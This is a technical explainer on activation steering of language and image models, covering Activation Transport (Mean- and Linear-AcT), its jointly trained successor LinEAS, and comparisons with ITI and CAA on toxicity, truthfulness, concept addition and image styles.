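A few hundred texts are far too few to estimate the covariances that a full affine map needs. Activation Transport (AcT), which Rodríguez and colleagues developed at Apple, avoids this problem by ignoring correlations and treating each coordinate as a separate one-dimensional transport problem. Each coordinate's map needs only two numbers, a multiplier and a constant. Gemma2-2B has 2,304 coordinates per activation and 52 normalisation layers that follow its attention and MLP blocks. AcT's maps for all 52 layers take up less than a megabyte, whereas full matrices would need about 1.1 gigabytes. However, AcT can fit every coordinate perfectly and still leave the correlations wrong, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

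### Fitting the maps

At each layer, AcT averages a sentence's activations over its tokens, so each sentence contributes one value per coordinate. CAA and ITI use only the last token. On Gemma2-2B, maps fitted to averages left 0.70% of continuations toxic and lowered MMLU accuracy from 53.1% to 51.9%. Maps fitted to last tokens left 0.47% toxic but lowered MMLU accuracy to 48.5%. Taking each coordinate's minimum or maximum over the sentence lowered accuracy even more. Later work, such as *Steering by Influence* (2026), still averages over tokens.

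AcT fits the map to sentence averages but applies it to single tokens, which vary more. This mismatch hardly matters for a mean shift, but it can matter for the multiplier, which depends on the relative spreads of source and target. For example, if the tokens within a toxic sentence resemble each other more than those within a non-toxic one, toxic averages will vary more than non-toxic averages, even when single tokens vary equally in both sets.

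Next, AcT sorts the n source values of a coordinate, a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, and the n target values, b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, and pairs them by rank. The sentences themselves needn't correspond in any way. Pairing by rank is the optimal transport plan in one dimension, and AcT fits a straight line to the pairs by least squares:

T(x) = ωx + β

ω = Σ (aᵢ − m)(bᵢ − m′) / Σ (aᵢ − m)²

β = m′ − ωm

where m and m′ are the source and target means. (The preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues has the target's squared deviations in the denominator of ω. The conference version corrects this.) The fitted map is called Linear-AcT. Fixing ω at 1 gives Mean-AcT, which adds m′ − m to each coordinate and is therefore a mean shift.

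If the source values are −3, −1, 1 and 3 and the target values are 1, 3, 3 and 5, the means are 0 and 3. The products of the paired deviations add up to 12 and the squared source deviations add up to 20, so ω = 0.6 and β = 3. Linear-AcT maps the four source values to 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8.

For two normal distributions, the multiplier would be the ratio of their standard deviations, which is 0.63 in this example. In general, ω equals that ratio times the correlation between the sorted source values and the sorted target values. The correlation is 1 when the two distributions have the same shape and a little lower otherwise, in which case Linear-AcT leaves the steered values slightly less spread out than the target.

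### Limiting the map to the observed range

With only a few hundred values per coordinate, the fit is least reliable in the tails. To remove a property such as toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore apply the map only to values between the smallest and largest source values they observed, and leave all others unchanged. They call this range the transport support. To add a property, they apply the map to all values.

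The AcT paper describes limiting the map to the range of the source sample as important when the source distribution is narrower than the target, which it calls typical of removing a property. Suppose the source, toxic text, has activations with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target, ordinary text, has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The map is T(x) = 3 + 2x. It works for toxic text, but AcT has no rule for deciding which activations to steer, so ordinary text goes through the same map. An activation of 3, the target mean, would move to 9, whereas a mean shift would move it only to 6. If the source sample runs from −3 to 3, the limit leaves every value above 3 unchanged, which is half of the target distribution. The limit also creates a jump, since 3 goes to 9 while 3.01 stays where it is.

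On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT without the limit raised perplexity on Wikipedia text further. Narrower ranges, down to the middle fifth of the source values, removed less toxicity. Among the settings that raised perplexity by less than 1, the full observed range removed the most toxicity.

### Fitting the layers in order

An edit at one layer changes the activations at every later layer, so AcT fits its maps one layer at a time. It fits the first layer's maps, runs the sentences through the model again with those maps in place, fits the second layer's maps to the resulting activations, and so on. This way, each map is fitted to the kind of input it will receive during generation.

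However, the source and target sentences both go through the edited model, so each later map moves edited source activations onto edited target activations, rather than onto those the original model produces for target sentences. Suppose the source mean is 0 and the target mean is 3. A shift of 3 at the first layer moves the means to 3 and 6. If the second layer passed these values on unchanged, the gap would still be 3, and the second map would add another 3. Fitting the maps in order therefore doesn't by itself prevent later maps from repeating an earlier correction. LinEAS, a successor to AcT, instead trains the maps of all layers together.

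The measured benefit of sequential fitting is small. On Gemma2-2B, it lowered toxicity from 0.65% to 0.56% with Linear-AcT and from 0.62% to 0.54% with Mean-AcT. The standard deviations across runs ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 percentage points, so these differences could easily be noise. On Llama3-8B, the differences were 0.02 and 0.03 points.

### Earlier methods as special cases

Rodríguez and colleagues classify earlier methods by multiplier and constant, including two that some of them had worked on. AURA weakens neurons in proportion to how well they distinguish toxic from non-toxic text, and Det-zero sets selected neurons to a constant.

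| Method | Multiplier ω | Constant β |
|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | 1 | difference between two prompts |
| CAA, ITI with the mean direction | 1 | target mean minus source mean |
| ITI with the probe's direction | 1 | the probe's direction |
| AURA | between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Det-zero | 0 | target mean |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | target mean minus source mean |
| Linear-AcT | fitted | fitted |

The scheme leaves out where each method acts. CAA edits one layer and ITI edits a few dozen attention heads, both chosen by a search, whereas Mean-AcT, as Makarov describes it, adds the DiM vector at every layer. Mean-AcT also averages over tokens and measures each layer's vector with the earlier edits in place. If Mean-AcT does better than CAA or ITI, the reason may be these differences rather than transport. Only comparing Mean-AcT with Linear-AcT isolates the effect of rescaling.

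### Strength as interpolation

Substituting T(x) = ωx + β into the blending formula (1 − λ)x + λT(x) gives

(1 − λ(1 − ω))x + λβ

which is again a multiplier and a constant. If the user fixes λ in advance and the edit follows a linear layer, one can write both numbers into that layer's weights, and steering then costs nothing while the model runs.

Rodríguez and colleagues intend λ to stay between 0 and 1. The earlier example can show what happens beyond 1. The source had mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the target had mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the transport map was 3 + x/2.

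| Strength λ | Starting from −4 | Starting from 0 | Starting from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 7 |

At λ = 2 the multiplier is zero, so every point lands on 6. This erases whatever the coordinate had encoded about the text, and later layers can't recover it from that coordinate. At λ = 3 the points are distinct again but in reverse order.

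A mean shift at λ = 2 sends the same three points to 2, 6 and 10, so they remain distinct for later layers. Yet the squared Wasserstein distance to the target is 10 for both maps. It measures how far the activations are from the target but doesn't show that the other map has destroyed information.

In general, a coordinate with a multiplier ω below 1 collapses at λ = 1/(1 − ω), which is λ = 10 when ω = 0.9. If ω is above 1, the values spread out further as λ grows. A real activation mixes coordinates of all these kinds, so it degrades gradually rather than vanishing at a single strength. Overshooting can do damage in other ways too, since a mean shift also ruins the text at high strengths.

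### Removing toxicity

Rodríguez and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. For each method, they report the layer type and strength that reduced toxicity the most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by less than 1. In this comparison, ITI uses the probe's direction.

| Model | Steering | Toxic continuations | Wikipedia perplexity | Output perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
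|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | none | 4.17% | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1% |
| | ITI | 0.74% | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6% |
| | Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6% |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B | none | 5.80% | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3% |
| | ITI | 1.60% | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7% |
| | Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5% |

On Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT cut toxicity by a factor of 7.7 and Linear-AcT by a factor of 7.5, a difference within the variation between runs. Mean-AcT raised Wikipedia perplexity less (by 0.23, against 0.81 for Linear-AcT) and lowered MMLU accuracy slightly less (by 1.5 points, against 1.8). On Llama3-8B, the two variants were practically indistinguishable.

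If side effects came mainly from activations unlike any that occurred in training, which was the original worry, matching the spreads should have reduced the damage, but it didn't. One possible reason is that Wikipedia sentences and exam questions aren't toxic to begin with, and a multiplier can move their activations much farther than a shift would, as in the example of the narrow source. MiMiC showed a similar pattern on GPT-2, where applying the full map to every activation more than doubled WikiText perplexity.

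Linear-AcT produced more varied output than Mean-AcT or ITI. Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a set overlap, so lower values mean more variety. The unsteered Gemma2-2B scored 0.130, Linear-AcT 0.134, Mean-AcT 0.140 and ITI 0.144. The differences are larger than the variation between runs, though all four values are close.

Both variants were also less sensitive than ITI to the choice of layer. On Gemma2-2B, ITI left 0.74% toxicity when it edited attention outputs, 3.08% on the normalisation layers after each block, and 4.50% on the MLP outputs, which is slightly worse than no steering. Linear-AcT left 0.90%, 0.56% and 1.30% on the same three layer types, and Mean-AcT left 1.06%, 0.54% and 1.30%. Since the mean shift is about as robust as the affine map, the affine map's rescaling can't be the reason for this robustness. Editing many layers at once may be part of the reason. *Beyond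 Steering Vector* (2026) reran Linear-AcT on AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards concepts, and found that it worked better on Gemma-2-2B-IT when it edited every layer than when it edited one.

### An independent rerun

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, reran both variants as baselines for their own method. They tuned each method to produce varied wording with low toxicity, then measured MMLU accuracy and the perplexity of the output under Mistral-7B.

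| Model | Toxicity: unsteered | Toxicity: Mean-AcT | Toxicity: Linear-AcT | Output perplexity, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.50% | 0.92% | 8.95, 8.70, 8.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.72% | 1.04% | 6.74, 7.92, 7.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 3.64% | 0.78% | 8.30, 10.03, 8.94 |

On the two smaller models, Mean-AcT reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT, though on Llama its output had higher perplexity and less varied wording. On Qwen-2.5-14B, Mean-AcT failed completely, while Linear-AcT cut toxicity to about a quarter of its original level. Neither variant changed MMLU accuracy much on any of the three models.

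The Qwen result is the strongest evidence for rescaling in these experiments, but other fixed vectors did work on that model. ITI lowered its toxicity to 0.96% and ActAdd to 0.16%, although ActAdd also lowered MMLU accuracy by 18 points. Something went wrong with this particular mean shift, and rescaling happened to fix it. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, Linear-AcT itself had little effect, reducing toxicity from 3.72% to 3.14%.

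Skifstad and colleagues' method reduced toxicity to between 0.12% and 0.18% on the three models in the table. It pushes activations along one fixed direction per layer, derived from the DiM vector, and sets the size of each push by how far the current activation falls short of a target value. These results suggest that adjusting the amount of steering to each activation can remove more toxicity than rescaling every coordinate, although output perplexity on Gemma-2-2B rose to 12.3.

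### Adding a concept to a story

Linear-AcT had its clearest advantage when Rodríguez and colleagues tried to add a concept instead of removing one. For each of seven concepts (football, clouds, babies, churches, books, flowers and balloons), they used 700 sentences about the concept as the target and 700 sentences about other things as the source. The steered Gemma2-2B wrote 500 continuations of "Once upon a time" at each steering strength, and Llama3-8B-instruct judged whether each one referred to the concept.

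With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often at about λ = 1, where the median share was 87% and the output's perplexity was 8.5. At higher λ, perplexity rose quickly and the concept appeared less often. Mean-AcT peaked at about λ = 2.5. ITI reached a similar share at a similar perplexity, but at a strength of about 5. Its best strengths for removing toxicity had been 8 on this model and 3 on Llama3-8B.

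The stories changed gradually with λ. For football, the unsteered model wrote about an old man who gathered mushrooms in the forest. At λ = 0.5 it wrote about a woman named Sarah who loved to play soccer with her friends, and at λ = 1 it wrote a short history of the game. With ITI at a strength of 10, the model still wrote readable sentences about football, but for clouds it produced fragments such as "cir cir circir".

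A calculation with normal distributions suggests why the best strength of a mean shift moves about. Assume that a concept fails to show up in the text when an activation lies more than two target standard deviations below the target mean. Full transport leaves 2.3% of activations there, whatever the source looked like. With a source standard deviation of 2, a target standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 3 between the means, the shift leaves 16% there at λ = 1 and needs λ = 1.67 to get down to 2.3%. If the two standard deviations are swapped, λ = 0.33 is enough. In general the shift needs

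λ = 1 + 2(s − s′)/(m′ − m)

so its best strength depends on the spreads, while that of the transport map stays at 1. Sentences on arbitrary subjects probably vary more than sentences about football, which would fit the peak above 1 for Mean-AcT. This is an illustration rather than an explanation of the experiment, since real text depends on thousands of coordinates at once.

### Truthful answers

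On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest likelihood. Gemma2-2B picked the true answer 21.1% of the time without steering, 25.1% with Mean-AcT and 26.0% with Linear-AcT. For Llama3-8B, the corresponding figures were 25.5%, 32.9% and 33.2%. Both variants did best at λ = 1. ITI reached 24.5% on Gemma2-2B and 30.1% on Llama3-8B, at strengths chosen so that its MMLU accuracy was no worse than AcT's, to within 0.1 percentage points.

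Most of the gain comes from the shift. Rescaling added 0.9 points on Gemma and 0.3 on Llama, and only the Gemma gain is larger than the variation between runs. On MMLU, Linear-AcT lost 1.6 points on Gemma and Mean-AcT lost 1.3, while both lost about half a point on Llama.

These results also depended heavily on which layers AcT edited. The figures above come from editing all the normalisation layers. When Linear-AcT edited the attention outputs, the MLP outputs or only the normalisation layers after each block, it scored between 21.7% and 22.5% on Gemma, barely above the unsteered model. ITI scored between 23.2% and 24.5% at every type of layer. AcT's robustness to the choice of layer therefore holds for toxicity but not for truthfulness. On Llama3-8B, applying Linear-AcT to the MLP outputs at λ = 1 also lowered MMLU accuracy by more than 4 points.

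Skifstad and colleagues used the free-form version of TruthfulQA and found much smaller gains. On Gemma-2-2B, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 48.6% to 50.1% with either variant. Their table gives identical Linear-AcT figures for Gemma and Llama, including the error margins, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

### Styles and unwanted objects in images

AcT works on image generators too, because they also compute activations layer by layer. Each activation belongs to a position in the image instead of a token, so AcT averages over positions to fit its maps, then applies the maps at every position. Rodríguez and colleagues tested it on two text-to-image models, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and FLUX.1 Schnell.

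To learn each of six styles (anime, art nouveau, cyberpunk, impressionism, sketch and watercolour), the researchers used 2,048 image captions as the source and the same captions with added style tags as the target. They then generated images from 512 new captions and used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to classify whether each image had the style. On SDXL, Linear-AcT at λ = 1 raised the share of images with the intended style from about 12% to about 95%, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. Both AcT variants were most effective at λ = 1 on SDXL and FLUX, while ITI was most effective at a strength of 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX.

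The published pictures show some differences that the scores don't capture. Mean-AcT failed to give one picture of a seaplane an art nouveau look, and ITI at its best strength added noise to the same picture. ITI also tended to exaggerate a style and distort the scene. Linear-AcT sometimes worked poorly too. For example, its sketch and watercolour maps hardly changed a FLUX picture of a cat.

Another experiment addressed a well-known weakness of image generators, which often draw a pink elephant when given a prompt that rules one out. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps from captions that mention a pink elephant, a white bear or a gorilla to the same captions without the animal. AcT removed the animals more effectively than ITI and kept more of the rest of the picture. ITI needed a higher strength, at which the scene itself often disappeared. Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT both succeeded in most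 of the published examples, so here too the shift accounted for much of the effect.

### Control without fewer side effects

Linear-AcT makes strength easier to set, but the experiments give little reason to expect fewer side effects. Its best strength was close to 1 for toxicity, concepts, truthfulness and image styles. This is useful when quality is difficult or expensive to measure, as with images, and when people want to adjust the effect themselves. Someone who steers one model for one purpose gains less, because trying a few strengths for a mean shift takes little effort.

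Even the advantage in control rests mainly on one experiment. Mean-AcT also did best at λ = 1 for toxicity, truthfulness and image styles, and the two variants had different best strengths only when they were used to add concepts to stories on Gemma2-2B. Much of the reason AcT is easier to control than ITI therefore seems to be that it measures strength in units of the gap between the means, which plain DiM does too.

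### Masked diffusion language models

In 2026 researchers extended transport maps to masked diffusion language models, which don't write from left to right. Such a model starts with a row of masked positions and predicts a token for each. It makes some of the predictions permanent, predicts the remaining positions again, and repeats this until no masks are left. A position's activations change from step to step as the text around it fills in, so a single map has to work in a wider range of situations than in an ordinary language model.

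Lek, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering in Masked Diffusion Models*, fit an affine map to pooled activations from contrasting prompts, so that the steered activations match the target's first and second moments (its mean and spread). As in AcT, adding a vector and shifting the mean are special cases, and so is directional ablation, which removes the component of an activation along one direction. Earlier work on steering masked diffusion models mostly aimed to suppress concepts, whereas Lek and colleagues used their map to improve instruction following. On LLaDA-Instruct, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream-Instruct, it raised accuracy by 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points without slowing generation. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from rescaling the activations and how much from shifting them.

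*Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) tests both DiM and coordinate-wise AcT on Dream-7B, a masked diffusion model. The average probability of negative sentiment in the output was 0.30 without steering, 0.44 with DiM and 0.42 with AcT. Perplexity was 7.0, 6.4 and 6.9, respectively. Each method ran at a single, untuned strength, so the results can't establish which is better, but they give no sign of an advantage for AcT.

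Aigueperse and colleagues mainly studied the order in which the model makes its predictions permanent. Normally the model starts with its most confident prediction. They instead gave equal weight to the model's confidence and to how much each predicted token contributed to the wanted sentiment. Without any steering, this raised the probability of negative sentiment from 0.30 to 0.71, while perplexity rose only from 7.0 to 8.0. Combined with the new order, DiM reached 0.80 and AcT 0.76. The method needs a classifier to score the unfinished text at every step, and in a test on LLaDA it made generation about 49% slower.

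The chosen DiM strengths were 3.0 on LLaDA and 0.7 on Dream, a roughly fourfold difference, while the AcT strengths were 0.35 and 0.4. This is consistent with AcT's scale carrying over between models better than a plain multiplier does, although both AcT values are well short of full transport.

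## Training the maps of all layers together: LinEAS

AcT fits each layer's map to that layer alone, although every edit also changes the inputs to later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) keeps AcT's multiplier and constant for each coordinate but trains the maps of all layers together. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues call the method LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering) and presented it at NeurIPS 2025 under the title *LinEAS*.

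### How separately fitted maps interfere

The earlier example had a source mean of 0, a target mean of 3 and a second layer that passes activations on unchanged. In that example, AcT's sequential fitting adds the shift of 3 twice, so the source mean ends up at 6 and overshoots the original target by 3. Measuring both gaps in the unedited model and adding both shifts gives the same result.

LinEAS compares steered source activations with target activations from the unedited model. If b₁ and b₂ are the two shifts, the quantity to minimise is

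(b₁ − 3)² + (b₁ + b₂ − 3)²

which reaches zero at b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 0. The second map learns to do nothing.

Fitting the layers in order would also solve this example if the target activations came from the unedited model. Joint training also helps when no early map suits every later layer, because it can make the match slightly worse at an early layer to improve it at a later one. Rodríguez and colleagues compare LinEAS with Linear-AcT only as a whole, so their experiments don't show how much each of the two changes contributes.

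### The loss

At each layer, LinEAS applies the map

T(z) = ω ⊙ z + b

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. A training batch has n source sentences, which run through the model with all the maps in place, and n target sentences, which run through the unedited model. For one coordinate at one layer, sort the steered source values into u₁ ≤ … ≤ uₙ and the target values into v₁ ≤ … ≤ vₙ. The loss is

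C = Σ (over layers) Σ (over coordinates) (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²

The innermost average is the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance.

Rodríguez and colleagues call this a sliced Wasserstein loss. The usual sliced distance projects two clouds onto many random directions and averages the one-dimensional distances. LinEAS uses only the coordinate axes, so its loss at a single layer doesn't depend on how the coordinates are correlated. For the round cloud and the ellipse in the earlier two-dimensional example, the loss is zero before any steering.

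Later layers mix coordinates, though, which can reveal the error. If the next layer added the two coordinates, their sum would have a variance of 2 in the source and 3.6 in the target. For Gaussian clouds, the loss at that layer would be (√3.6 − √2)², or about 0.23. Some wrong correlations can therefore affect joint training through the loss at later layers, although the maps can only rescale and shift single coordinates.

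### The sparsity penalty and the training step

To leave most of the model alone, LinEAS can add a penalty γR to the loss, where

R = c₁ Σ (|ω − 1|₁ + |b|₁) + c₂ Σ √d (|ω − 1|₂ + |b|₂)

Both sums run over the layers. Here |·|₁ is the sum of absolute values, |·|₂ is the ordinary length of a vector, and d is the number of coordinates in the layer. A multiplier of 1 and a constant of 0 leave a coordinate unchanged, so R measures how far the maps are from the identity. The c₁ term pushes individual multipliers and constants to those values. The c₂ term can push all of a layer's multipliers or all of its constants to them at once, which lets training switch off the maps for whole layers.

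One training step works as follows:

1. Run a batch of source sentences through the model with the current maps.
2. Add up the distances to the stored target activations over all layers.
3. Use backpropagation to work out how the total depends on every multiplier and constant, and adjust them all slightly to lower it. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Shrink every ω − 1 and every b towards zero by a small threshold, setting those below the threshold to exactly zero. Then shrink each layer's vectors as a whole.

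For example, with a threshold of 0.01, the fourth step changes a multiplier of 1.05 to 1.04 and a multiplier of 1.004 to exactly 1. The toxicity experiment used 1,000 training steps, with γ set to zero except in the sparsity tests.

### Removing toxicity with 32 sentences per side

Rodríguez and colleagues fitted every method to 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a collection of labelled online comments. They scored continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and from a harder set called Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). The preprint gives these results for Gemma2-2B:

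| Steering | Toxic, RTP | Toxic, TET | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00% | 13.39% | 14.79 | 53.0% |
| CAA, middle layer | 4.93% | 14.04% | 14.88 | 51.5% |
| CAA, every layer | 0.80% | 2.44% | 23.52 | 26.9% |
| ITI | 1.17% | 7.15% | 14.00 | 52.8% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.60% | 7.76% | 14.78 | 52.4% |
| LinEAS | 0.73% | 4.02% | 15.46 | 52.2% |

LinEAS cut toxicity on RTP by a factor of 5.5 and cost less than one point of MMLU accuracy. On the three other models its effect was smaller:

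| Model | Toxic, RTP: unsteered | ITI | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | MMLU: unsteered, LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00% | 1.87% | 1.50% | 1.07% | 61.0%, 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30% | 2.83% | 2.23% | 2.30% | 48.3%, 48.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92% | 2.97% | 2.25% | 1.88% | 74.3%, 73.6% |

A much stronger competitor was a small set of extra weights trained by reinforcement learning. The same classifier supplied the reward and scored the final results. LinEAS matched this method on RTP for Gemma2-2B and Qwen-1.5B, but the reinforcement-learning method did better on TET for all four models. On Qwen-7B, for example, its toxicity rate on TET was 6.6%, compared with 15.4% for LinEAS. The preprint's abstract describes LinEAS as on par with fine-tuning. The NeurIPS abstract describes it as competitive with methods that have access to strong supervision, which fits these results better.

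The tables show each method on the type of layer where it worked best, which was normalisation layers for LinEAS and attention outputs for ITI and Linear-AcT. When all three edited the attention outputs, the advantage of LinEAS over Linear-AcT mostly disappeared. On Gemma2-2B, toxicity was 2.10% with LinEAS and 1.60% with Linear-AcT. On Qwen-7B, LinEAS left slightly less toxicity than Linear-AcT (2.00% against 2.25%) but lowered MMLU accuracy by two points more than Linear-AcT did.

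On the normalisation layers, however, fitting each layer separately could increase toxicity. Linear-AcT raised DeepSeek-7B's toxicity from 4.30% to 5.62% and ITI raised it to 7.23%, while LinEAS lowered it to 2.30%. In DeepSeek-7B and the Qwen models, the edited normalisation layer receives the whole residual stream just before the MLP, so its activations include the effects of all earlier edits, whereas an attention output contains only what one block is about to add. Joint training thus seems to help most where one would expect edits to interfere with each other most.

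### Whether the fixed vectors got a fair test

Applying CAA at every layer reduced toxicity in Gemma2-2B about as much as LinEAS did, but it lowered MMLU accuracy almost to the 25% expected from random guessing. However, CAA normally edits one layer. Using it at every layer can cause the interference that LinEAS is meant to prevent, because the residual stream carries each added vector forward to all later layers.

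To see how large the overshoot could be, suppose that each of Gemma's 26 layers adds one unit to the gap between toxic and non-toxic text, so that the gap is 1 after the first layer, 2 after the second and 26 after the last. Adding the full gap at every layer then adds 1 + 2 + … + 26 = 351 units in total, 13.5 times the gap after the last layer. This assumes that CAA measures all its vectors in the unedited model, as it usually does, and that later layers pass the shifts on unchanged. The factor of 13.5 is only illustrative, but a model shifted several times too far would probably fail at exam questions with any kind of map.

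The small sample made matters worse. If every one of the 2,304 coordinates has variance 1, the error in a difference of means from 32 sentences per side has an average squared length of 2,304 × (1/32 + 1/32) = 144, which corresponds to a length of 12. With 1,024 sentences per side the length falls to about 2.1. Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the experiment with that many sentences, again on Gemma2-2B:

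| Steering | Toxic, RTP | Toxic, TET | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, every layer | 0.70% | 3.17% | 16.38 | 46.4% |
| ITI | 0.30% | 2.68% | 14.65 | 52.0% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.07% | 6.08% | 14.85 | 52.4% |
| LinEAS | 0.95% | 3.46% | 15.82 | 51.3% |

CAA lost 7 points of MMLU accuracy instead of 26, so noise caused much of the earlier collapse. ITI also adds a fixed vector at every layer, but to the attention outputs. It beat LinEAS on all four measures here, so adding a fixed vector need not be harmful.

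On the other three models, ITI removed less toxicity than LinEAS. On Qwen-7B with 1,024 sentences, for example, ITI left 2.33% toxicity and LinEAS left 1.52%. But ITI had lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy on all three. Rodríguez and colleagues reported ITI at a strength of 0.5 for all four models, the best overall setting in a simple search, so tuning the strength for each model might have closed some of the toxicity gap. The most informative comparison would be LinEAS with every multiplier fixed at 1, which would jointly train only mean shifts. The preprint doesn't include it, so how much LinEAS gains from reshaping the distribution is unknown.

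### Truthfulness and the amount of data

LinEAS has its clearest advantage over Linear-AcT when data are scarce. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B picked the true answer 37.8% of the time without steering. With 32 training samples, Linear-AcT lowered this to 32.2% and cut MMLU accuracy from 74.3% to 59.2%, while LinEAS raised TruthfulQA accuracy to 40.1% and left MMLU accuracy at 73.9%. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT raised truthfulness slightly more than LinEAS, but it lowered MMLU accuracy to 27.6%.

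With 1,024 samples, the order reversed. Linear-AcT reached 42.6% on Qwen-7B, while LinEAS reached 39.6%. Both kept MMLU accuracy within half a point of the unsteered model's. Linear-AcT was also ahead on Qwen-1.5B and Gemma2-2B.

Part of the advantage with small samples may come from stopping the training early. In the toxicity experiment on Qwen-7B, 100 steps changed the output only mildly, 1,000 worked well, and 10,000 gradually harmed the model's general ability, which Rodríguez and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A closed-form fit can't be stopped early, because it directly computes the best match to the sample, including its noise.

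### Changing one unit in a hundred

Rodríguez and colleagues then raised γ on Qwen-7B from 0 to 0.1. The maps could act on about 1% of coordinates (roughly 1,000 out of 100,000) instead of nearly all of them and still remove about as much toxicity. Perplexity and MMLU accuracy both improved. With 1,024 sentences per side, between 1% and 5% of coordinates were enough.

Which coordinates remain depends on the penalty, so they don't necessarily show where the model stores the concept. In maps for adding concepts to Gemma2-2B's stories, the penalty on individual coordinates favoured layers 14 to 16, and the penalty on whole layers favoured layers 5, 8 and 9. The selected coordinates still carry some meaning. Across 83 pairs of concepts, LinEAS maps were more alike when people had judged the two concepts to be similar, and a suitable penalty strengthened this correlation.

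### Combining two concepts

With fixed vectors, steering towards two concepts means adding v₁ + v₂. Combining two affine maps is less simple, because

T₂(T₁(x)) = ω₂ω₁x + ω₂b₁ + b₂

If both multipliers are 0.5, the combined map leaves only a quarter of the original spread. It also halves the first concept's shift, so the order of the maps matters. The second map also receives activations that the first has already moved, although it was trained only on ordinary text.

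To test combinations of maps, Rodríguez and colleagues trained a map for each of five concepts (day, night, elephant, football and fishing), using 50 sentences about the concept and 50 general ones. They applied the maps in pairs while Gemma2-2B continued "Once upon a time", and used another model to judge which concepts appeared.

| Share of stories with | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Prompt naming both concepts |
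|---|---|---|---|
| the concept, one map applied | 82% | 73% | – |
| a given concept, both maps applied | 17% | 52% | 39% |
| both concepts, both maps applied | 1.3% | 19% | 17% |

The LinEAS figure of 19% is for maps trained with both parts of the penalty. Without any penalty it was 16%, so most of the improvement comes from joint training and little from sparsity. For elephant and fishing, 25 of the 200 LinEAS stories contained both concepts, including one about a thirsty baby elephant that walked up to a man who was fishing. Only two of the Linear-AcT stories contained both, and those two were barely grammatical.

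Even so, four out of five LinEAS stories lacked at least one of the concepts, and a simple prompt did nearly as well. The experiment also didn't test fixed vectors, which are the obvious baseline because they can be combined by addition.

### Image styles and training time

In the image experiment, Rodríguez and colleagues steered DMD2, a text-to-image model run in a single generation step, towards five styles. Ten people looked at 100 combinations of prompt and style and chose the picture that best blended the two while staying faithful to the original image. They preferred LinEAS 63.3% of the time, Linear-AcT 24.4% and ITI 12.4%. LinEAS and Linear-AcT scored almost the same on an automatic measure of similarity to the style (0.30 and 0.29). The experiment used 32 captions per side to fit the maps, whereas the original AcT experiments used 2,048, so the conditions again favoured LinEAS.

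Joint training takes longer than a closed-form fit. With 32 sentences per side, ITI took 4 seconds, Linear-AcT 16 seconds, LinEAS about 9 minutes and reinforcement learning 99 minutes. For images, 50 training steps instead of 1,000 give good results in most cases, according to the notes in the published *LinEAS* code. LinEAS and Linear-AcT use the same kind of map during generation, so they require the same amount of computation when applied at the same layers.

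### Giving more weight to the best examples

Both methods give every target sentence equal weight, even though a sentence labelled "football" may mention the game only in passing. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan weight the sentences by how strongly each expresses the concept.

They estimate this with influence functions, which approximate how a model would change if it trained slightly more on a given text. They begin with prompts that have two possible endings, one with the concept and one without. For example, "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" can continue with "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". The model's log probability per token for the first ending, minus that for the second, measures its inclination towards the concept. Averaging the gradients of this difference over many prompts, after rescaling them to equal length, gives a direction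 q in the space of the model's weights. The score of a text z is then

score(z) = −qᵀ (G + δI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's prediction loss on z. The matrix G records how sensitive predictions on ordinary text are to each change in the weights, and the small number δ makes the sum invertible. Multiplying by the inverse discounts changes that would disturb the model's behaviour in general. An exact G would be far too large, so Dixon and colleagues approximate it for the MLP weights from 100 Wikipedia extracts and compute a separate score for each layer.

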